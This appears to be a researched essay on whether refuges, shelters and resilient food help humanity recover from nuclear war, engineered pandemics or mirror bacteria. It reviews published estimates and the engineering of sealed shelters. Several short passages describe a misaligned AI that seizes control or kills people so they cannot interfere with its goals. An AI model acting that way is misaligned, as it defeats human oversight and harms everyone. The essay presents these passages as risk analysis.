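# Refuges, shelters and resilient food: why they help against nuclear war and pandemics, and whether they help against misaligned AI

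## What are refuges, shelters and resilient food meant to do?

Refuges, shelters and resilient food are meant to keep some people alive, fed and organised through a global catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, an extreme pandemic or a large asteroid impact, so that society can recover afterwards. They do not make the catastrophe less likely. Governments built many shelters during the Cold War. The idea of a refuge for the whole human species is newer and comes mostly from academics who study human extinction.

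### The main terms

A shelter protects its occupants from a hazard for a limited time. A large hardened shelter, especially a government one, is usually called a bunker. Switzerland is the standard example of a country with shelters. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, reported some 300,000 communal bunkers there, with food for four and a half months and more places than the country had inhabitants.

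A refuge is also meant to help with recovery. In *Existential Risks* (2014), the philosopher Karim Jebari proposed a refuge along these lines, an underground settlement of about 150 people, far from any city, with its own food and power. Its residents would be there before the catastrophe began and could repopulate the Earth after it. A Swiss communal bunker is not a refuge in this sense, because its occupants expect to come out after some weeks or months into a country that still exists.

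Resilient food is food that people can produce at scale when there is too little sunlight for most ordinary farming. Soot from burning cities, sulphate from a very large eruption or dust from an asteroid impact could block enough sunlight to cut harvests worldwide for years. Some bacteria, for example, grow on natural gas in a closed tank and produce edible protein without light. A refuge holds a few hundred people at most, while resilient food is meant to feed everyone still alive when harvests fail.

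An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. Examples would be an engineered virus that killed everyone, or a permanent collapse of civilisation, even if small farming communities survived for a very long time. An event can be much less severe and still count as a global catastrophe, which Jebari defines as one that kills at least ten million people on at least two continents. The Second World War was a global catastrophe but not close to an existential one.

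A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) gives an example, which it calls speculative, of a system that improves itself rapidly and unexpectedly, becomes powerful, and kills humans so that they cannot interfere with its objectives. In an AI takeover, a misaligned system seizes lasting control over the world. It could do this without killing anyone.

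### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that harmful events happen all the time but almost none threaten the human species. They attribute this to three layers of defence, each of which stops most of the harms that reach it.

The first layer is prevention, which keeps a catastrophe from starting. An example is a safeguard that stops a faulty early-warning system from triggering a nuclear launch. The second is response, in which people try to contain a catastrophe before it becomes global, as when health authorities detect an epidemic early and slow its spread. The last is resilience, which helps humanity survive a global catastrophe once it has happened. People live in many places, some out of contact for months at a time and some with years of stored food, and a few survivors might be able to rebuild. To cause extinction, a catastrophe has to kill everyone or prevent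 a long-term recovery.

The layers give a simple formula. Let c be the probability that a given risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g the probability that this catastrophe then becomes global, and e the probability that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction. The probability of extinction from that risk is

p = c × g × e

Suppose, for illustration, that a certain kind of war has a 10% chance of starting this century, a 50% chance of growing into a global catastrophe if it starts, and a 2% chance of ending in extinction if it grows that far. Then p is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.1%. Halving any of the three factors halves p, so taking one percentage point off the 2% reduces p as much as taking five points off the 10%. The authors therefore advise asking which factor a given amount of money can halve the most times, and warn against comparing absolute changes.

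A factor close to 100% is usually a poor target. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage is global at once, so spending on response would achieve little, and the paper favours spending on deflecting asteroids and securing food production instead. Where all three layers have a fair chance of working, diminishing returns favour spending on each, at least when the budget is large enough to use up the cheapest options in any one layer. The paper leaves open how to divide money between different risks.

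Refuges, shelters and resilient food are mainly meant to reduce e, the chance that a catastrophe, once it has happened, ends in extinction. If e is widened to include permanent collapse, it becomes the non-recovery probability. The paper acknowledges that its layers overlap. Shelters for a whole population, or enough resilient food to prevent a worldwide famine, would also make the catastrophe smaller, so they partly belong to the response layer.

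How a refuge or a food supply lowers e depends on how the catastrophe would reach the last survivors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish several routes. People carry a pandemic with them, so survivors need isolation from other people (a "vector risk"). A nuclear winter ruins the environment people live off, so survivors need food that does not depend on it (a "habitat risk"). A war could also destroy so much that society loses an ability it needs in the long run and succumbs centuries later to something an advanced civilisation would have survived (a "capability risk"). In an "agency risk", somebody or something, such as the AI in their example, sets out to reach everyone. They note that a deliberate adversary can anticipate survival plans, but they also mention refuges like Jebari's as a possible help against agency risks.

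### From civil defence to the survival of the species

Cold War bunkers had narrower aims. Switzerland built them to save as many of its citizens as possible. The United States spent billions of dollars on bunkers to keep a working chain of command after a nuclear strike, which officials call continuity of government. One of these, Mount Weather, was at first an all-male facility, according to Beckstead, so its planners were almost certainly not thinking about repopulation. Jebari says that Cold War shelters in general were not built to carry humanity through an existential catastrophe and would not be enough to do so.

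In a 2007 paper on reducing the risk of human extinction, which Beckstead quotes at length, Jason Matheny wrote that there were bunkers for leaders and vaults for seeds, but he knew of no remote, self-sufficient and permanently occupied refuge meant to preserve humanity. He thought building one on Earth might be more cost-effective than building one in space. He based its size on the work of the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued the same year that a refuge for as few as 100 people would significantly improve humanity's odds of survival. Repopulating the planet from 100 people would take thousands of years, which Matheny considered a small setback compared with extinction.

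Hanson's own argument begins with the statistics of disasters. In many kinds of disaster, Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, points out, the chance of an event of severity S greater than s falls off as a power law:

P(S > s) = k × s^(−α)

When α is below 1, the rare huge events account for most of the expected harm. Hanson uses 0.41 for deaths in war. Nobody has data on wars that kill most of humanity, so anyone using the curve has to guess what happens at its far end. One guess is a hard cutoff, where people differ so little in their ability to survive that a war slightly worse than one that kills nearly everyone kills everyone. On that assumption, the chance of extinction is about one in a thousand per year, and a refuge is pointless because the population would almost never end up near the borderline between survival and extinction.

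The other guess is that people differ a great deal in how remote they are, what they have stored and how well they can defend it. Hanson models this by making the number of dead, D, depend on severity S and total population T through 1/D = 1/S + 1/T. For very severe events, the number of survivors is then roughly T²/S, so a war twice as severe leaves half as many people alive rather than none. The yearly chance of killing everyone drops below one in three million, while the chance of leaving fewer than 100 people is about one in 500,000. In some outcomes, then, a few extra survivors determine whether humanity recovers. If recovery takes at least 100 people and some measure lowers that minimum to 50, the rate of events that leave too few people to recover falls by about a quarter (0.5 to the power 0.41 is 0.75).

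Hanson calls the figure of 100 somewhat arbitrary. He bases it on genetic studies suggesting that groups of about seventy people founded the populations of Polynesia and the Americas, but he also mentions an estimate that a sexually reproducing species needs at least ten thousand members. The hundred would also have to be close together. If survivors were spread over the planet and could not meet, many thousands might be necessary.

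Hanson suggests filling a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with the tools they use, because a hundred people could not run an industrial economy, and perhaps not even a farming one. Their machines would soon break down, and most of their books would describe things they could not make. The occupants might rotate between the refuge and a protected region where they could keep their skills fresh. He pictures well-stocked secret rooms deep in a mine, with some way to watch the surface and block the entrance. If the group could start again at all, he expects humanity to return to its present numbers and productivity within twenty thousand years.

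Jebari applies a principle from engineering to refuges. Engineers who build a nuclear plant assume that something will fail in a way they did not foresee, so they add independent barriers, each of which should be sufficient by itself. He regards a refuge as such a barrier against extinction, including extinction from causes nobody has thought of yet. People must therefore live in it all the time. Someone who enters only after an alarm may already carry a microbe with a long incubation period. Jebari would draft residents as for jury service, mostly between 18 and 40 years old, quarantine them for some weeks before entry and replace them about once a year. The refuge would have indoor farming and a small nuclear reactor so that it could sustain them for decades if necessary.

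Jebari and Hanson disagree about equipment. Jebari worries that the easily mined coal and oil are gone, so he wants solar cells, manufacturing equipment, manuals and databases in the refuge to shorten the return to industry. Hanson thinks depleted resources would matter little and the speed of recovery is a minor concern as long as recovery happens. Their disagreement depends on whether a group of that size could keep any modern equipment running. Neither paper offers a test, though Hanson recommends isolating real people near a trial refuge to see how they manage.

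### Cost per life and cost per generation

Jebari roughly estimates the cost of his refuge by comparing it with an Ohio-class submarine, which has a reactor and a crew of 155 and costs about $2 billion. He allows that the refuge might cost ten times as much. Even $2 billion comes to more than $13 million per resident, and the residents benefit only if the catastrophe happens.

Beckstead concedes that refuges have an unimpressive cost per life saved, but says they might still have an exceptionally low cost "per future generation allowed to exist". A rough calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that everyone else dies and the $2 billion refuge saves its 150 residents. Ignoring running costs, it would save 0.15 residents in expectation, at about $13 billion per life, which is far too expensive for a health programme. But everyone born later would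 descend from those 150 people. If humanity then lasted ten million years, which Jebari gives as the average for a successful mammalian species, there would be some 400,000 more generations of 25 years each. A one-in-a-thousand chance of securing them is worth 400 generations in expectation, at $5 million per generation.

The second calculation needs an empirical premise and a moral one, which is that it matters a great deal whether future people come to exist. Many philosophers accept a similar premise, but *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a study of how the public judges human extinction, also describes the view that extinction is bad mainly because of the deaths of people now living. On that view, killing everyone is not much worse than killing nearly everyone, and the money should go to whatever prevents the most deaths. Prevention then has a clear advantage, because halving c reduces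 p as much as halving e does and also prevents deaths in catastrophes that would have stopped short of extinction.

The empirical premise is the one-in-a-thousand chance, a number chosen here only for the arithmetic. It has to be the chance that recovery happens only because of the refuge. Beckstead doubts that refuges would often make this difference, since other people would usually survive too. If the chance is one in a million, the cost per generation rises from $5 million to $5 billion.

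The survivor asymmetry is the claim that nuclear war and pandemics would probably leave survivors able to rebuild, while a takeover by misaligned AI would not. If it is correct, refuges, shelters and resilient food may be worth paying for to protect against nuclear war and pandemics, but they are useless against misaligned AI.

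## In which catastrophes would a refuge decide whether humanity survives?

Beckstead describes building a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that the people in the refuge will survive it, and that they will then be able to help civilisation recover when people outside could not have managed without them. Unless all three hold, there is no distinctive case for the refuge. The third condition is the most demanding, because it fails whenever enough people outside survive with food and useful skills.

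### Six classes of catastrophe

Beckstead takes the roughly fifteen hazards that earlier writers on extinction had proposed and asks whether the occupants of a refuge would survive each one and make a difference afterwards. He sorts the hazards into six classes and leaves aside how likely each one is.

| Class | Hazards | Beckstead's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Overkill | Runaway AI, alien invasion, self-replicating nanomachines that consume the biosphere, physics accidents, the shutdown of a simulated universe | The occupants would die too |
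| Underkill | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Civilisation would recover anyway |
| Long-term environmental damage | Climate change, gamma-ray bursts, supernovae | The damage would outlast the stay in the refuge |
| Sole survivors | Perhaps engineered pandemics and cobalt bombs | People elsewhere would very probably survive as well |
| Global food crisis | Nuclear war, very large eruptions, asteroids and comets | The refuge would hold a tiny share of the world's food, but might keep it safe |
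| Social collapse | Extreme pandemics, world wars | The refuge would hold a tiny share of people and skills, but might keep them organised |

Beckstead puts runaway AI in the first class because he pictures it as a very powerful hostile force that would have little trouble killing any survivors. He gives no further argument for this.

Earthquakes count as underkill because rock breaks before they can get much stronger than about magnitude 9.6. The 1960 earthquake in Chile was about that strong and came nowhere near a global catastrophe. This limit is an objection to Hanson's treatment of earthquake severity as a power law. The objection doesn't apply to war, the hazard behind his figure of 0.41, because no comparable limit caps the number of people a war can kill.

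Hanson, Matheny and Jebari placed some of their hopes in the fourth class, where a small group in a refuge outlives everyone else. Beckstead finds almost no catastrophes that belong in it. Even nuclear war would not kill everyone directly. He cites an American government study from 1979, when arsenals were larger, which estimated that an all-out exchange would kill 35–77% of Americans and 20–40% of the Soviet population within thirty days. That would leave tens of millions alive in each country, not counting people elsewhere, though the famine afterwards is the greater danger.

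A cobalt bomb is a nuclear weapon with a casing that the explosion would turn into radioactive cobalt-60, which loses half its radioactivity every 5.3 years. About 4% would remain after 25 years, so people underground might need food for decades, and existing shelters generally hold at most a year's supply. But no country appears to have built such a bomb, and a 1950 analysis cast doubt on whether the material could spread evenly enough to kill everyone. The remaining candidate is an engineered pandemic, though Beckstead thinks it would be extremely hard for even that to reach every isolated group.

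Beckstead responds to Jebari's argument about unforeseen causes of extinction by pointing to the known hazards. He says that nearly all of them do too much damage for a refuge to help, do too little for one to be needed, or work through hunger and collapse, and he expects the unknown ones to do the same. This is a reasonable guess, but it generalises from a short list of events, most of which have never happened.

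He is more open to refuges in a food crisis, though he doubts that such a crisis would cause extinction. Human ancestors survived the Toba eruption about 74,000 years ago, and people today would start with grain stores, livestock, fisheries and the food in shops and homes. A refuge could add very little to these supplies, but it could keep its own food from everyone else. If there is enough food for some people but not for all, fighting or equal sharing might leave nobody with enough. A secret, well-stocked refuge could avoid both, though an armed group that seized a grain elevator might too.

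Beckstead expects more than one person in 10,000 to survive a social collapse. Today that would be over 800,000 people, many of them farmers and hunters, and most houses, farms and mines would remain. Scattered survivors might lack organisation, whereas a refuge would have skilled people, tools and food in one place. He considers this advantage, together with isolation, the most promising argument for refuges. Still, he conjectures, without arguing it in detail, that ordinary biosecurity, nuclear security and trials of emergency food production would do more than refuges.

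The sorting covers only one catastrophe at a time. Independent catastrophes are much less likely to happen together than separately, but one catastrophe can cause another. A war that led to both famine and an epidemic would be harder on hunter-gatherers and island farmers than famine or an epidemic alone.

### Refuges that already exist

The third condition is harder to meet because many people already live or work in places that would provide some of the protection a refuge would. Beckstead listed several such places, with figures from 2014 or earlier.

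Switzerland now has more than 370,000 shelters, up from an earlier figure of 300,000, according to *How Switzerland became the nuclear bomb shelter capital of the world* (Schmitz, 2026). The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Shelters for the population* says there are in principle places for everyone, though some inner cities and outlying areas have too few. Only about 5,000 of the shelters are public, and Swissinfo reports that the ageing shelters are increasingly unsuited to modern weapons. The government has decided to renew public shelters more than forty years old.

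At least nine countries have bunkers for continuity of government. Much about the American bunkers is secret, and Beckstead doubted that officials would have time to reach them after a missile warning. Private companies also sell places in shelters, and one, Radius Engineering, estimated around 2010 that 10,000 people on three continents had access to its shelters.

Submarine crews are isolated for months at a time. Alexey Turchin, a researcher on extinction risks, and the ethicist Brian Patrick Green made the first detailed study of submarines as refuges, *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017). They counted 130 to 150 active nuclear-powered submarines worldwide and guessed that 35 to 70 were at sea at any moment. Few of the crew were women. The US Navy had chosen 50 women for its Ohio-class missile submarines in 2016, but each boat has two crews, so only a handful would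 be aboard any one of them.

The last group consists of peoples who avoid contact with the outside world. Beckstead took his figure of over 100 from the advocacy organisation Survival International, which in October 2025 counted at least 196 uncontacted groups in ten countries. The increase probably reflects a more thorough count. According to Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025), about 95% of them live in the Amazon, and nine in ten face intrusion by loggers, miners or drillers. Survival International warns that half the groups could be wiped out within ten years unless governments and companies act. Beckstead thought it would be very hard for one catastrophe to kill all these peoples at once, but that is less certain if nearly all of them live in one region and outsiders keep intruding.

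### Submarines as refuges

In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) are much more hopeful about refuges. Their "gold standard" is a surface-independent refuge, which needs nothing from the Earth's surface and could be underground, under water or in space. They also want it to be secret and permanently occupied by enough people to start again. Isolation would protect the occupants from the catastrophe and from desperate people outside. This helps with Beckstead's second condition, but a better refuge doesn't change how many people survive elsewhere.

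Turchin and Green propose submarines as a cheap way to get much of this isolation, since navies already have them. An Ohio-class submarine, the model for Jebari's cost estimate, carries 24 missiles of 59 tonnes each. Replacing the missiles would free 1,416 tonnes for supplies, enough to last the crew five years at 5 kg per person per day. They think a submarine could also go about five years without a dockyard overhaul, but no crew is known to have stayed under water for more than about three months. As cheaper steps, they also suggest putting more women in existing crews and storing seeds, books and survival equipment on board.

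It is uncertain whether one crew could restart the human population. Conservation biologists often use a "50/500 rule", under which a population needs 50 breeding members to avoid serious inbreeding and 500 to stay adaptable in the long run. A crew of 155 falls between the two. Turchin and Green think it could be enough, based on the same genetic studies of Polynesia and the Americas that Hanson uses. They report that marriage between first cousins raises the rate of birth defects from about 3% to at most 5%, and they suggest carrying frozen eggs, sperm and embryos from a more varied group. But an accident could easily take a crew below the minimum. They put the chance that a submarine refuge would secure human survival at roughly 1 to 10%, depending on the event.

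Turchin and Green also answer Beckstead directly, with what they call a quick calculation. Asteroids about 10 km across are roughly thirty times rarer than those 1 km across, and 100 km asteroids are thirty times rarer again. If 1 km asteroids are too small to threaten humanity, 10 km asteroids are survivable in submarines and 100 km asteroids kill everyone, then these groups make up about 97%, 3% and 0.1% of impacts. Refuges would then be useful in thirty times as many impacts as those that nobody could survive. Turchin and Green say that some hazards do not follow this pattern. In particular, they think a malicious superintelligence would always be too deadly for refuges to help.

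The calculation also assumes that people left on land after a 10 km asteroid impact could not recover without submarines, which Beckstead disputes. The rarity of such impacts has no bearing on whether they could. Turchin and Green themselves expect more people to survive on land than in submarines in the most plausible catastrophes. Their better argument is that a trained crew could help scattered survivors organise, which is close to the use Beckstead had already allowed.

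They disagree with Beckstead most about likelihood. They expect biotechnology to make engineered pandemics one of the main dangers of the century, possibly with several pathogens released together. They also take radioactive contamination from cobalt weapons or attacks on nuclear power stations more seriously than he does. If they are right, his "sole survivors" class is still small, but the events in it deserve more attention than he gave them.

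### Islands and whole countries

Islands are easier to live on than submarines. In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green suggest using islands for long, relatively mild catastrophes and submarines or bunkers for short, violent ones. They look for a remote island with 100 to 1,000 inhabitants, its own food and energy, a harbour, and high ground in case of a tsunami. They especially like Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean, some 3,000 km from Réunion. It has no airport and is home to 3,000 sheep and about 45 people at a research station. It also has no large trees for building ships, so survivors might never be able to leave.

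Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two researchers from New Zealand, consider whole countries as refuges. Their 2020 paper, *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, compared 20 sovereign island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders, using nine areas relevant to resilience. Their later *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* combines 14 indices into a score from 0 to 1, with Australia first at 0.71, then New Zealand at 0.64 and Iceland at 0.58. They want a refuge that can preserve a technological civilisation, which takes far more people than preserving the species.

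In a 2022 study of sunlight-blocking catastrophes, Boyd and Wilson first looked for islands that could still feed themselves in a severe nuclear winter, then assessed how well each society would keep functioning. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland again had the best prospects. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands would have plenty of food but could not sustain an industrial society without trade.

*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of 152 documents, also favours Australia. This is not independent confirmation, because Boyd co-wrote the review and it draws on his earlier work. Jehn and colleagues find no place that is resilient to every kind of global catastrophe. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland all depend on trade. Australia's alliance with the United States could also make it a nuclear target, New Zealand has active volcanoes and little industry, and Iceland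 is far enough north to cool sharply.

Covid-19 was a partial test of the idea. Jehn and colleagues report 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people on islands, against 194.3 elsewhere, even though islands generally scored worse on health security. Places that aren't islands can also keep a disease out. Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams found that China and Western Australia both served as refuges during the pandemic's first two years, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022).

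Covid was mild compared with the pandemics that could threaten humanity. The 1918 influenza was deadlier, and its outcomes on islands were more extreme. American Samoa enforced a quarantine and had no deaths, according to Turchin and Green. *The emergence of a suburban penalty during the 1918/19 influenza pandemic* reports that about 22% of the population died in neighbouring Western Samoa. Isolation can leave people with little immunity, so a single infected ship may do more harm on a remote island than in a large port.

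The island studies weaken the case for a purpose-built refuge in one respect. Turchin and Green think New Zealand, whose population they put at 4.7 million, could keep roughly mid-twentieth-century technology and repopulate the Earth within several centuries. If it did, an underground settlement of 150 people would make almost no difference to whether humanity survives. This is a good argument for helping a few countries to prepare instead of building Jebari's refuge.

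### A pandemic that spares only isolated peoples

Suppose someone releases a pathogen that spreads for months before anyone falls ill, then kills nearly everyone infected. Australia and New Zealand close their borders too late. Submarine crews run out of food, come ashore and catch it. Only uncontacted peoples survive, because nobody carried the disease to them.

This is close to the best case for a refuge, but humanity might well survive without one. If the 196 groups averaged 50 members, a number chosen only for illustration, almost 10,000 people would be left. Some groups are probably too small to last alone. Turchin and Green estimate that North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, probably has fewer than 100 people. Groups in the Amazon would have a better chance of meeting others and intermarrying. They also have the hunting and farming skills that Hanson wanted in a refuge.

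A determined attacker could reach even isolated peoples. Beckstead imagines someone spraying a pathogen over them from aircraft, or designing one that animals carry to them. A sealed refuge might then hold the only survivors, if the attacker did not find it too.

If the isolated peoples do survive, the case for the refuge depends on whether they would ever rebuild an industrial civilisation. Beckstead cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who argued that industry grew out of a particular scientific culture in Europe and might otherwise never have appeared anywhere. If so, a few hundred survivors with some scientific education could contribute more to recovery than thousands without it. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, so people would probably develop it again. But the industrial revolution began only once and then spread, so history offers little evidence about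 whether it would happen again.

A refuge also could not simply hand industry on to its descendants. A population of 150 growing at 1% a year would take almost 900 years to reach a million. Throughout that time, people with no factories or laboratories would have to keep teaching their children what these were for. Turchin and Green note that people copied ancient texts with religious devotion after the fall of Rome. They also warn that survivors who live by looting ruins may lose the skills to make things, so even a large number of survivors would not guarantee recovery. Both ideas are plausible, but Turchin and Green give no evidence that either applies to a group as small as 150.

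Who survives matters here because of what they could rebuild. The lives of isolated peoples are worth as much as anyone else's, and their descendants might live well for hundreds of thousands of years without industry. Someone who thinks the worst thing about extinction is that there would be no more people has little reason to pay for a refuge in this case. The reason is stronger for those who think permanently losing advanced civilisation would be nearly as bad, but only to the extent that the refuge makes that loss less likely.

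## How would a sealed refuge work against an engineered pandemic?

A sealed refuge would protect its occupants by keeping them away from infected people and from contaminated air, water and supplies. Distance protects uncontacted peoples from infection, but a refuge would need filters, airlocks and quarantine that kept working for as long as the danger lasted. Hospitals, laboratories and armies already use most of the necessary equipment, but it is much less certain that it would work well enough, for long enough, against the worst pathogens.

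### Keeping the air clean

A fan blows filtered outside air into the sealed space. If it supplies air fast enough, the pressure inside rises slightly above the pressure outside, so air flows out through any small gaps instead of in. *CBR Threat Protection* (2020), American government guidance on safe rooms, calls such a room Class 1. A Class 2 room has filters but little or no extra pressure, so contaminated air can still seep in. The filtered air supply in a Class 1 room also stops carbon dioxide from building up, which would otherwise limit how long people could stay.

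Engineers have pressurised part of an existing building with filtered air, in a case the National Academies describe. They first looked for leaks between the protected floors and the rest of the building, because a tighter space needs less air to hold its pressure. A separate system then supplied about 560 cubic metres of filtered air a minute.

A typical high-efficiency (HEPA) filter stops 99.97% of particles, so 3 in 10,000 get past it. If a second filter stops the same share of what is left, 9 in 100 million get past both (0.0003 × 0.0003).

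With filters this good, even a tiny leak matters more than the filters do. Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a report from the research organisation RAND, give a formula for the concentration of particles indoors as a share of the concentration outdoors:

indoor ÷ outdoor = (S × (1 − E) + L) ÷ (S + L + R)

Here S is the flow of filtered air, E is the share of particles the filters stop, and L is the flow of air leaking in. R is the rate at which particles settle, die or end up in air cleaners inside. S, L and R are in air changes per hour. Suppose the fan replaces the air once an hour and R is zero. With no leaks, the result is 9 in 100 million. If L is 0.001, a thousandth of the filtered flow, the result is about 1 in 1,000. The leak then lets in about 11,000 times as many particles as the two filters do, so a third filter would make almost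 no difference.

Positive pressure is meant to keep L at zero. This can fail if the fan stops, someone opens a door, or wind pushes on the walls harder than the air inside does. Ulrik Horn calculates in *Last Line of Defense* that fairly common gusts exert more than 100 pascals, which may exceed the pressure inside. Horn, an engineer who has started a company to make inflatable shelters, would therefore put them inside a garage or warehouse. He found no experiments on positive pressure at the level of protection he wants, so he relies on calculations and the opinion of a cleanroom specialist. Patel and colleagues, who include Horn, list leakage into pressurised buildings as an open research question.

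### Letting people in

Air filters can't stop a pathogen that an infected person carries into the refuge. In a pandemic that spreads from person to person, this is the main danger, because outdoor air away from people contains little of the pathogen. Jebari's refuge would take in about 150 new residents a year. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of still carrying the pathogen undetected after quarantine, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.999^150, or about 14%. In practice, most of the risk would come from the last group to enter before anyone noticed the pandemic.

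Quarantine works only if it lasts longer than the pathogen can go undetected. Jebari's "some weeks" would be enough for most known respiratory diseases. But in *The Four Pillars* (2025), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, then head of biosecurity at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), points out that HIV usually takes eight to ten years to cause severe symptoms, and he imagines a similar pathogen that spreads through the air. An earlier list of projects, *Concrete Biosecurity Projects* (Snyder-Beattie and Alley, 2022), proposed rotating teams through a refuge and testing them in ways that do not depend on knowing what to look for. One such method is metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample. It could in principle reveal any pathogen with DNA or RNA, but it could miss an infection that left very little of either in the sample.

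Anyone outside the current crew would have to enter after an alarm, which might be too late. Snyder-Beattie wants systems that would detect any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world had caught it. If infections double every three days, they would have to detect it by the time about one person in a thousand had been exposed. A family of four that sealed itself in then would have roughly a 0.4% chance of bringing the pathogen along, assuming its members caught it independently. If it sealed itself in fifteen days later, the chance would be about 12%. A shelter already stored at home would therefore be much more useful than one delivered two weeks after the alarm.

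Supplies and returning workers would have to enter through an airlock that also cleans surfaces. High-security laboratories use airlocks and chemical showers to keep pathogens in, and Patel and colleagues base their strongest design on such a laboratory, reversed to keep them out. Horn considers entry and exit perhaps the most vulnerable part of his own shelter. The only well-tested method he found is used in laboratories that raise germ-free animals, which are moved between cages through tunnels sterilised with hydrogen peroxide vapour. People using such a tunnel would have to wear sealed suits with their own air supply. A staffed refuge could avoid most of this decontamination by keeping its door shut once the pandemic began.

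### Living inside

Horn recommends drawing water from a well into an old aquifer, which surface water can take more than a century to reach. One of his shelters would have to eject up to 50 litres of waste a day without letting anything flow back, which he warns may be harder than it looks. The fan needs reliable power, so he suggests solar panels and batteries, with a propane generator for long cloudy periods. Stored food would cost about $1,200 per person per year, but vitamins and fats might not keep, so he would also grow some plants indoors. Patel and colleagues would add pressure sensors and particle counters so that the occupants could put on respirators as soon as something failed.

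The occupants might stop coping or cooperating before the equipment fails. In Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona, eight people lived together for two years from 1991. They split into two hostile groups of four, but they kept the complex running and finished the mission. In Moscow in 2010–11, six men completed a 520-day simulated flight to Mars, though one reported symptoms of depression in most weeks. Researchers have found that low mood, poor sleep and irritability are common over the winter at Antarctic stations, and that about one person in twenty develops a psychiatric disorder. At that rate, seven or eight people in a crew of 150 would develop one.

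These results are moderately encouraging about a year's rotation in normal times, but they are less informative about a refuge after a catastrophe. Polar and simulation crews are mostly screened volunteers who know when they will go home, while Jebari's residents would be draftees who, after a pandemic, would have lost nearly everyone they knew. A crew of 150 has some advantage over a crew of six or eight because people could avoid those they disliked, which a family or two in an inflatable room could not do. Patel and colleagues leave the psychology of their shelters to future research.

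### When to come out

*CBR Threat Protection* tells people to leave a safe room once the danger outside has passed. After a chemical leak, the emergency services can tell them when it is safe, but after a pandemic that killed nearly everyone, the occupants would have to work that out for themselves. *Fønix* (2022), the launch announcement of a Swedish shelter project led by Horn, says they might leave once they had found a way to deal with the pathogen, or once it had disappeared, at least locally, or changed into something milder.

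A pathogen that can live only in people will disappear from a region once nobody there is infectious. If it can also live in animals, it might infect the crew years later. The crew could test animals and surfaces near the refuge, then ask a few volunteers to live outside for several months before the rest followed. None of the proposals sets out a procedure like this, although leaving too early would defeat the refuge's purpose. Snyder-Beattie and Alley suggest that a refuge might be able to develop and distribute its own medical countermeasures. The crew would then depend less on waiting, but they would need a laboratory and people to run it.

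### Mirror bacteria

Waiting usually helps in a person-to-person pandemic, but it might not help against mirror bacteria, which the biologist Katarzyna Adamala and colleagues warned about in the journal *Science* in December 2024. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things mostly use one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so immune systems and the microbes that normally eat bacteria might fail to recognise it. Patel and colleagues cite this work for the possibility that such a bacterium could grow in the environment and infect many kinds of animals and plants. Nobody is known to have made one, and how it would behave outdoors is very uncertain.

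Such a bacterium could persist in soil and dust without any human hosts, so avoiding other people would not be enough. Snyder-Beattie compares the result to everyone becoming severely immunocompromised. He notes that doctors kept David Vetter, a boy with almost no immune system, alive for twelve years in a sterile room and a plastic "bubble".

The isolated groups that Beckstead expected to survive a pandemic could not escape mirror bacteria carried by dust, so a refuge might hold the only survivors. But they would need somewhere to go afterwards. If the bacteria remained, crops and livestock might die too, and a crew of 150 would be waiting for medicines that nobody outside was making. Horn and Snyder-Beattie both say that staying inside is not a long-term solution. Patel and colleagues assume that medicines could become available after a year, but only if the workers who keep society running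 are still alive. Mirror bacteria therefore increase the need for shelters, but protecting millions of people would be better than hiding a few hundred.

Patel and colleagues assume that outdoor air contains an average of 10,000 mirror bacteria per cubic metre over the first year. Someone who breathes one cubic metre an hour would inhale about 88 million of them in that year (10,000 × 8,760 hours). They also assume that one bacterium is enough to infect a person, so a refuge would have to reduce exposure by a factor of about 100 million. Engineers call this 8 "logs", one for each factor of ten.

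Horn wants 14 logs, six more than Patel and colleagues, because three of his assumptions together make his requirement about a million times stricter. He assumes a thousand times as many bacteria in the air as they do. He counts all the air that enters a four-person shelter, which he rounds up to roughly ten times what one person breathes. He also allows only a 1% chance that a single bacterium gets in during the year, whereas Patel and colleagues allow an average of about one per person.

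Horn's stricter standard makes more sense for a small refuge. Patel and colleagues say that under their standard, fewer than half of essential workers would be infected. But if everyone had the same average exposure of 0.88 bacteria and the bacteria arrived at random, about 58% of people would inhale at least one (1 − e^−0.88). A refuge crew could not tolerate a rate close to that.

It is uncertain whether filters can reach 14 logs. In Cold War tests at the Los Alamos laboratory, cited by Horn, filters in series removed 12 logs of plutonium dust on average and 10 at worst. Patel and colleagues cite 1970s research at the same laboratory as a sign that each extra filter may add less protection than the one before. They know of no structure tested even to 8 logs, and they expect sensitive enough instruments to be hard to find. Some relevant results may be secret, because *UFC 4-024-01*, an American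 military building standard, refers readers to a restricted document for protection during long events.

Work outdoors is a bigger problem, because someone has to maintain the power stations and deliver food. By Patel and colleagues' formula, a worker who spent four hours a day outside would need a suit that cut exposure by a factor of about 15 million. (They print 43.8 million, apparently because they used the wrong number of hours.) The best suit Horn found cuts exposure by a factor of more than 50,000, and Snyder-Beattie gives a figure of about a million for suits with their own air supply. Patel and colleagues hope a fully sealed suit would do better, but have no estimate of how one performs in practice.

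### Three designs and what they cost

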